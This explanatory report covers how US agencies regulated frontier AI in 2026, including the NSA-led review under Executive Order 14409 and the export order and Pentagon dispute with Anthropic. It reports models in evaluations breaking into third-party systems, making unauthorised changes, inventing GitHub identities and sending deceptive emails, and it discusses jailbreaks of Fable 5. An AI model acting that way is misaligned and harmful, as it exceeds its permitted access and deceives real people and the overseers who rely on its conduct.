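# Who regulates frontier AI in practice, and the role of defence and intelligence agencies

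## What regulating frontier AI means and who has a hand in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, summarise a contract and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Regulating frontier AI means influencing what these companies build, who may use it and on what terms. By early December 2026, the European Union and some US states had passed statutes to do this, but the US Congress had not. American officials nonetheless delayed releases that year and helped decide which customers could use new models, mostly through requests, agreements and powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

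There is no single legal definition of frontier AI. Some laws define it by the amount of computation used in training. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. This definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

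### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on text and other data in a very large computing run, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Staff test the result, and commonly use it inside the company to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has seen it. The developer usually then gives access to a limited group. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a few partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak. For a public release, the developer may keep the model on computers it controls and let customers use it over the internet, or it may publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download.

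An outsider could step in at any of these stages. Before training, a government can restrict the supply of advanced chips. During training, US federal agencies had little to offer beyond advice. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that three of them had issued ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent in training or evaluation breaks its operators' rules. The practices range from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government.

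Government testers can examine a model between training and release if the developer lets them. They can also examine it after release, but fewer remedies remain. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published weights. By the time US testers assessed GLM-5.2, anyone could download it, because the Chinese company Z.ai had published its weights in June 2026.

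Internal use is awkward to regulate because the model is already acting on real systems and outsiders may not know that it exists. The executive order offers the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with other trusted partners. Because that period is tied to outside access, a company could use the model internally for months beforehand. Some members of Congress want to start earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment too.

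### Formal authority and practical control

Formal authority over a model means a legal power, normally from a statute, with a penalty for anyone who ignores it. Practical control means the ability to delay, change or withdraw the model, whatever its source. In most regulated industries the two go together. An aviation authority, for example, has the legal power to ground an aircraft and can do so in practice. In American frontier AI, formal authority and practical control stopped going together in 2026.

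OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case. In June, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the model's release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' approval even for a limited rollout. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, describes the government as "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Altman went along with this but told his staff that it was not how he wanted to work in the long term. Under the executive order signed that month, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

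Something similar had already happened with Mythos. Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, but the White House refused and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal standing to refuse, but thought Anthropic would have been unwise to test this.

In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve AI releases. Both statements could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a government can decide whether a model is released without issuing approvals if no developer will release one over its objection. Neither developer did so in these two cases.

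The explanation for why the companies complied is partly inference. The government making the requests also has binding powers, which it may soon use against a company that refuses. Weeks before the GPT-5.6 arrangement, OpenAI had seen a federal directive force Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. However, a licensing statute would normally give a developer published criteria and a way to appeal. Under the present arrangement, developers can choose whether to hand over a model, but the government can label it as covered either way. Christopher Koopman of the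 Abundance Institute objected that the label rests on a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

### The levers

The mildest regulatory tool is access for testing, in which a developer lets a government body examine a model, often under a written agreement. In the United States the main civilian tester is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) lists new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and counts more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The stated aims are to share information and encourage voluntary improvements, and nothing in the announcement gives CAISI a veto.

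Export permission is much stronger. Under export law the government can forbid a company to give a technology to foreign persons without a licence, which can include foreign nationals inside the United States as well as customers abroad. The government tried this on software once before, in the early 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, learned that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before he could publish an algorithm. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a looser control list in November 1996. According to SAN, the case ended without a final appellate verdict because the government had relaxed the rules first. The precedent therefore helps AI developers less than it might appear to, and courts have treated code as protected speech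 only in narrow circumstances.

The government is also a large customer and can use its purchasing to change a product. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove its guardrails on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. The pressure in this case was for fewer safeguards, so an agency may have control over a developer without being concerned about safety.

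Most people take regulation to mean statutory duties backed by fines. California requires developers to file information on catastrophic risks from their models, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026), and the EU AI Act puts duties on developers that sell in Europe. The future of the American state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws they find "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to displace state laws with federal law, known as pre-emption, and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first national AI framework*. Lawmakers still had not agreed on pre-emption by December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst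 harms* (2026).

Liability works later than any of these. A court can make a developer pay for harm that its model has caused, and the prospect of paying may make the developer more careful beforehand, to a degree that depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, while the March framework would stop states from penalising developers for what a third party unlawfully does with a model. Criminal law is aimed mainly at misuse. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its civil and criminal cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises the memorandum, which is directed at foreign state actors, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud and other unlawful conduct.

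The remaining lever is the developer's own decision about whether to train a model, whom to show it to and when to switch it off. Every other lever works by changing or overruling that decision. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. In September 2026 six chief executives also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. It is hard to say how much of this was the companies' own decision. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House set a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors, but iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report on the same talks, describes the year-end date as a commitment by the companies.

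### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

Recent American documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where this text says AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to make the change in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his reason: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House hoped the change would improve the public's souring view of the technology.

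The order changes only the name. It defines super intelligence as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. Older orders, regulations and contracts keep their wording, so Executive Order 14409 still refers to AI. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition.

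"Superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use it for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every intellectual domain, a sense that Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets beside the legal one. Confusing the two can matter. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and under the order's definition that ban would cover spam filters.

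### The institutions

The table lists the bodies that come up most often. A lever is "binding" if ignoring it breaks the law. Binding levers apply to the developer unless the entry names someone else.

| Institution | Type | Main lever | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defence and intelligence | Classified cyber testing; decides which models count as covered | Developers cannot refuse the label; giving access is voluntary |
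| CAISSI | Civilian, in the Commerce Department | Unclassified testing by agreement | No |
| CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency | Civilian, in Homeland Security | Security directives and guidance | On civilian federal agencies; not on developers |
| Commerce Department | Civilian | Export permission | Yes |
| Pentagon | Defence | Contracts and supply-chain risk designations | Yes, within defence work |
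| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence | Chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI | No |
| White House offices | Civilian | Requests to delay or limit a release | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Civilian | Cases against unfair or deceptive business practices | Yes, through orders and courts |
| US states | Civilian | Statutory duties, penalties and lawsuits | Yes, unless federal law displaces them |
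| European Commission's AI Office | Civilian | Supervision and fines under the EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Civilian | Testing by agreement | No |
| Developers | Private | Decision to train, release, restrict or withdraw | They carry it out themselves |

In Washington, the bodies that examine models mostly cannot stop them, and the strongest binding powers come from laws on exports and purchasing. But CAISSI belongs to the department that controls exports, and the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so a worrying test result can easily reach an official who can act on it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists coordination with defence and intelligence bodies among the centre's tasks.

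It is harder to say whether the Director of National Intelligence regulates frontier AI. His task force warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. It then held its first meeting, where nobody discussed new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Whether such a warning amounts to control depends on what companies believe will happen if they ignore it.

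People who accept this description still disagree about who should be in charge. Some would leave it to the companies, some to the defence and intelligence agencies, and some to a civilian regulator with the power to block a release. Others want independent auditors to do the checking, and still others think governments must oversee frontier AI together. They also disagree about why legislation has come so late, whether government reviewers can find the dangers they look for, and whether anyone can hold those reviewers to account when their reviews are secret.

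## How US security agencies review models before release

### From a civilian institute to the NSA

Government testing of frontier models in the United States began as civilian work. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, its standards agency. NIST then reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that other frontier companies had not signed similar ones.

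Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The institute stayed open, and in June 2025 it became CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift over these years from safety, such as giving models human values, to security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

The security agencies became involved because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said in April 2026 it would give first to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the underlying worry that frontier models could find old, overlooked flaws in the software of crucial systems. Finding such flaws is close to the NSA's usual work, and a standards agency has much less experience of it.

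The White House drafted an order in May and then shelved it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to those the lead agencies must consult.

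### What Executive Order 14409 says

Most of the order is about defending computer networks. Section 3, a short section on frontier models, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmarking process that measures how well a model can hack, and a voluntary framework through which developers can hand models over. The table follows the White House's text, which differs in places from summaries of it.

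| Task | Who leads or decides | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark; design the voluntary framework | Treasury; the NSA, for the Pentagon; CISA, for Homeland Security | National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff; the president's science adviser; NIST, for Commerce |
| Make the determination on covered models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; science adviser; director of CISA; other Pentagon officials as appropriate |
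| Form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director; the NSA; CISA |

Treasury helps build the test, but the order gives it no stated role in deciding which models count as covered. The lead agencies consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, on the test's design, but NIST has no stated role in the decision either. The government's most experienced civilian testers therefore have no guaranteed say in which models are covered.

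The order is loosely drafted on the key question of who decides which models are covered. Subsection (a) tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" for covered models and then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read literally, the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't say who applies it to a particular model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the order to mean that the director decides individual cases too. The difference may be small in practice, because whoever sets the threshold for a secret test largely determines which models meet it.

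Subsection (b) lists what developers may do under the framework. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partner stage, and the order does not limit how long that stage lasts. The clause does not mention public release, although news reports often describe a 30-day review before release to the public.

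Subsection (c), on mandatory licensing and preclearance, only prevents officials from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing requirement. It does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, which would include export control. It also says that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the order to get back a model that reviewers had kept for 45 days.

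The order is meant to widen access to these models as well as to check them. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days later Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA is therefore reviewing products that its own staff may want to use, which gives it a reason to want early access regardless of how dangerous it thinks a model is.

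### The framework finished in August

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline, and on 4 August White House staff briefed a small group of companies on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, Nolan reports, but the White House decided not to publish it.

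Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. The reported definition doesn't closely match the order, which covers only cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open models. The definition could include other dangers, but it excludes every model whose weights the developer publishes. The framework reportedly adds that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

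Nolan points out that excluding open models leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The exclusion still has some logic, because reviewing a model that anyone can download achieves little. Some American companies that publish weights fear it will lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Axios also reports that during the 30 days the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". It is unclear whose employees these are. Nolan thinks the rule may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, it would be a large concession, because no other part of the system covers internal use. The rule could instead limit government employees. The order's wording fits this reading better, since it makes the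 government's access subject to protections against insider risk.

It is also unclear whether the framework is classified. In August a White House official treated it as unclassified and told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for this document, including Exemption 1, which covers classified information. Both positions could be right if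 only parts of the document are classified, but the government also said that it could not separate out anything fit to release.

### One model's path to release

A developer that has nearly finished a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws may want to ask the government whether the order covers it. The order doesn't name an office to contact, and Axios reports that a mix of administration officials will run the review. It is also unclear when the developer should submit the model, because the order refers to models "under development", but in August officials encouraged companies to send versions as close to public release as possible.

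The model then goes through a secret benchmark with a secret threshold, though officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework* reports that a White House official would not tell reporters which metrics the testers use or how they will report results. The developer can estimate from its own tests how the model will do, but it cannot check that estimate until the government responds.

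The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the officials in the table. The order sets no deadline for this step, doesn't require the director to give reasons, and provides no way to appeal. The published text doesn't specify whether the 30 days can start before the director has decided.

The developer of a covered model can decline to go further. If it goes ahead, the government gets access for up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It also warns that gathering details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a good target for attackers. The testers' day-to-day work is not public.

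The order does not specify what happens when the time runs out. It includes no pass or fail decision, and it does not require the reviewers to recommend changes or the developer to make them. A developer that hears nothing could release the model. If the reviewers object, the order gives them no power to stop the release, so they would have to persuade the developer or find an official who can stop it under some other authority.

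Next the developer and the government choose the trusted partners. The White House has not named them or published criteria for choosing them, and Axios reports that it is unclear whether a foreign government could be one. Conner also asks whether the framework stops a developer from sharing its model with other governments. If so, it would affect the UK AISI, which also tests models before release.

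The public launch is then up to the developer. By this point the government has had the model for at most 30 days. The partners have had it for as long as the developer and the officials thought sensible, with no published limit.

### Incidents before a model reaches review

A review of near-finished models comes too late to prevent some dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, in several cases during tests. An outside testing company, Irregular, misconfigured an evaluation, which gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access it was not supposed to have. The model then exploited a flaw in a third party's service and made unauthorised changes to that party's systems, according to Nolan's summary of The Information's account.

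Nolan also reports that UK AISI, a government body, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included inventing identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails to people who maintain software on it. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it makes an accident more likely. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is now building network controls and live monitoring.

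The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October apply to this earlier stage, before the developer has offered a model for review. If companies follow the advice to notify the government, officials could hear about a dangerous model well before the 30 days begin. A company could still keep an incident quiet unless another law required it to report.

### Which releases the government delayed

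There is good public evidence that the government held back two models in 2026, Mythos and GPT-5.6. In April, Anthropic itself restricted Mythos to a small group of partners it had chosen, and the government later refused to let that group grow. Both cases came before the framework existed, so they are not evidence of how it works.

The evidence for GPT-6 Astra shows only contact with the government. Herald Business reports that Sam Altman visited the White House in the summer to present the model and discuss the testing framework, but does not mention a request to delay it. Evidence that the government delayed Google's Gemini 4 Argon is also lacking. A staged launch by itself is weak evidence of a government delay, since developers also start with small groups for their own reasons, as Anthropic did in April.

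Two cases are publicly known, but the real number could be higher. The framework is unpublished, the benchmark is classified, and a company may prefer not to announce that officials had concerns about its product. If a developer moved a launch by two weeks after a private conversation, the public would probably never learn of it.

### Whether review is voluntary

Critics doubted from the start that the framework was voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" and notes how much machinery it builds for a scheme that nobody has to join.

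Developers may not be free to refuse a review, because most of them want the government's business. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a company with such an agreement that refused an NSA review would be refusing a request from its own customer. TechTarget makes the same point about any supplier bidding for federal contracts, and says it is not known whether review will be voluntary for them in practice.

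Export controls are a stronger reason to cooperate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the government can use them against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to a second-hand summary in Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic, which he said came under such controls two hours after it refused to withdraw a model. Nobody has independently confirmed this. By his account, the dispute was about withdrawing a model that the government considered compromised, not submitting one for review. There is no public case of the government penalising a developer simply for declining the 30 days.

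The companies have also had some success in bargaining. The 90 days in the May draft became 30, and the largest developers saw the framework before it was final. This suggests that the firms had some choice about taking part. But people also negotiate over things they know they can't avoid, and the companies would have had less reason to push for 14 days if they thought they could ignore the review.

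The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make such reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests, before first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government failed to finish the review in time.

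That last rule would give developers a protection they now lack, because a White House request to wait, like the one OpenAI received in June, has no expiry date. Mandatory review under the bill would be stricter than the order as written, since the NSA could attach conditions, but it might be less burdensome for developers than the way officials treated GPT-5.6.

The claim that review is voluntary only in name is largely true for a large developer of closed models that sells to the Pentagon and has foreign customers or staff. It fits poorly for a company that publishes its weights, which the framework leaves out, or for a smaller one whose models are too weak to be covered. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the government's action against Anthropic affects other companies' willingness to comply. This effect matters because a threat can influence companies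 that have never received it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Michael is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on social media on 4 October. Its head is Jay Clayton, who had then been Director of National Intelligence for two months. Clayton was previously a federal prosecutor in New York and, in Trump's first term, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, although it houses CAISSI and administers the export controls.

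Trump's announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), gives the Force the job of coordinating federal AI work so that America "continues to lead the World". The Force is to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The announcement gives it no power to test, license or block a model. Clayton has emphasised speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, arguing that being first would help the country deal with the dangers.

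The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play. It is also reviewing how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other failures, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

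The Force's leaders have shown little interest in new laws. On 4 November Michael said that the Force would set out, within a week or two, all the laws and regulations that already apply to American AI developers. He hoped this would give the public confidence in the companies. He described the alternative as "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He had earlier told The Information that existing laws were more than sufficient, a view he based on his own reading and on what Ferguson had told him.

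The Force can draw on other agencies for enforcement. The Justice Department's similarly named task force is that department's main point of contact with the Force. According to Bracewell's summary of the founding memorandum, prosecutors should notify the Justice task force, when it asks, before they seek charges or settle a case involving AI. This helps the White House coordinate with prosecutors but gives Clayton's group no legal power of its own.

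So far the Force has mostly worked through meetings with the companies. On 3 December its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the signatories of the September accord, and set dates for some of the promises in it, including the hiring of auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list of deadlines. By the end of 2026 the companies are to announce how they will monitor their models to keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance. The Force's own report is due around 1 February, 120 days after Trump's announcement.

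## Two cases in which Washington restricted a developer

Unlike the NSA's reviewers, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have powers that bind a developer, and both used them against Anthropic in 2026. In March the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's products from its systems after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use. In June an export order led the company to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone for about 18 days.

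### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a smaller group. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department told the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

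A law firm's guide in the National Law Review calls this the first known time the US has applied export controls to a particular frontier model. The government had never had to explain how a model could be exported while staying on a company's own computers.

### How export law reaches a hosted model

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, partly through public lists of controlled items. The bureau can act more quickly by sending an "is-informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The June letter took this form, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which analyses the text Bloomberg published on 16 June.

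The letter covered both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign national. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a company in San Francisco gave controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, for instance, the law would treat this as an export to India.

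Letting someone use a hosted model probably does not count as releasing it. The user receives answers to prompts, but not the weights or the source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations do not cover. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model.

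Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this, so it could hardly dismiss the danger. But under the regulations, giving someone object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated more strictly.

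The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This was an odd choice because the order covered nationals of every country. The letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but that provision doesn't settle whether access is an export.

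Other legal routes also had problems. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if someone needed them to develop a controlled item, but the letter named the models rather than their answers. Commerce might have put the models on its control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. Treasury's sanctions powers already reach some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from them.

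The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. Export law may therefore let the government restrict who can use a model inside the company that built it, which Executive Order 14409 does not do.

### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone "to ensure compliance". To cut off only some users, it would have had to sort them by nationality, which an online service doesn't normally know.

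Indirect use was a harder problem because businesses had connected the models to sales platforms, code-management systems and autonomous agents, which pass on requests from many people. The National Law Review warned that a company could make a deemed export if a foreign contractor reached the model through one of these tools. Anthropic often could not have identified that person. An order about some users therefore had the effect of recalling a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

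### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Cyber Security News (2026) traces the concern to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers, and mentions a fear that the technology might be diverted to people who should not have it. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to the restricted version.

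The Pentagon's Emil Michael says Anthropic refused to withdraw a model just before the letter. If he is right, the letter followed a dispute that Anthropic did not mention in its statement.

Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but anyone with the demonstration could check this last claim by trying it on GPT-5.5.

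The two sides also seem to have applied different standards. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total working with Anthropic to try to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably could not be eliminated, and that it would rely on monitoring to catch people who used them. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

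This argument is strong if the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker if it exposed abilities that only Mythos had, because a small flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. Anthropic said that none of the jailbreaks disclosed to it had exposed such abilities. The government's letter neither supported nor contradicted that claim.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). The NSA's concerns may have prompted the order, but Commerce did not need the NSA or anyone else to approve it.

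Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard.

### How access returned

On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cyber Security News quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, including for deemed exports. Lutnick therefore lifted the requirement entirely instead of licensing particular customers or countries. The quoted sentence contains no conditions, but Anthropic may have made promises in return that it does not mention. The withdrawal does not show whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw or officials had decided it was less serious than they first thought.

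A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models were informational materials. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left a court little time to rule on the legal question. The encryption dispute of the 1990s ended in much the same way.

### The Pentagon's contract dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had begun the previous autumn. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company's $200 million Pentagon contract dated from July 2025. The terms of use for defence work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for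 Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

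The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that operation.

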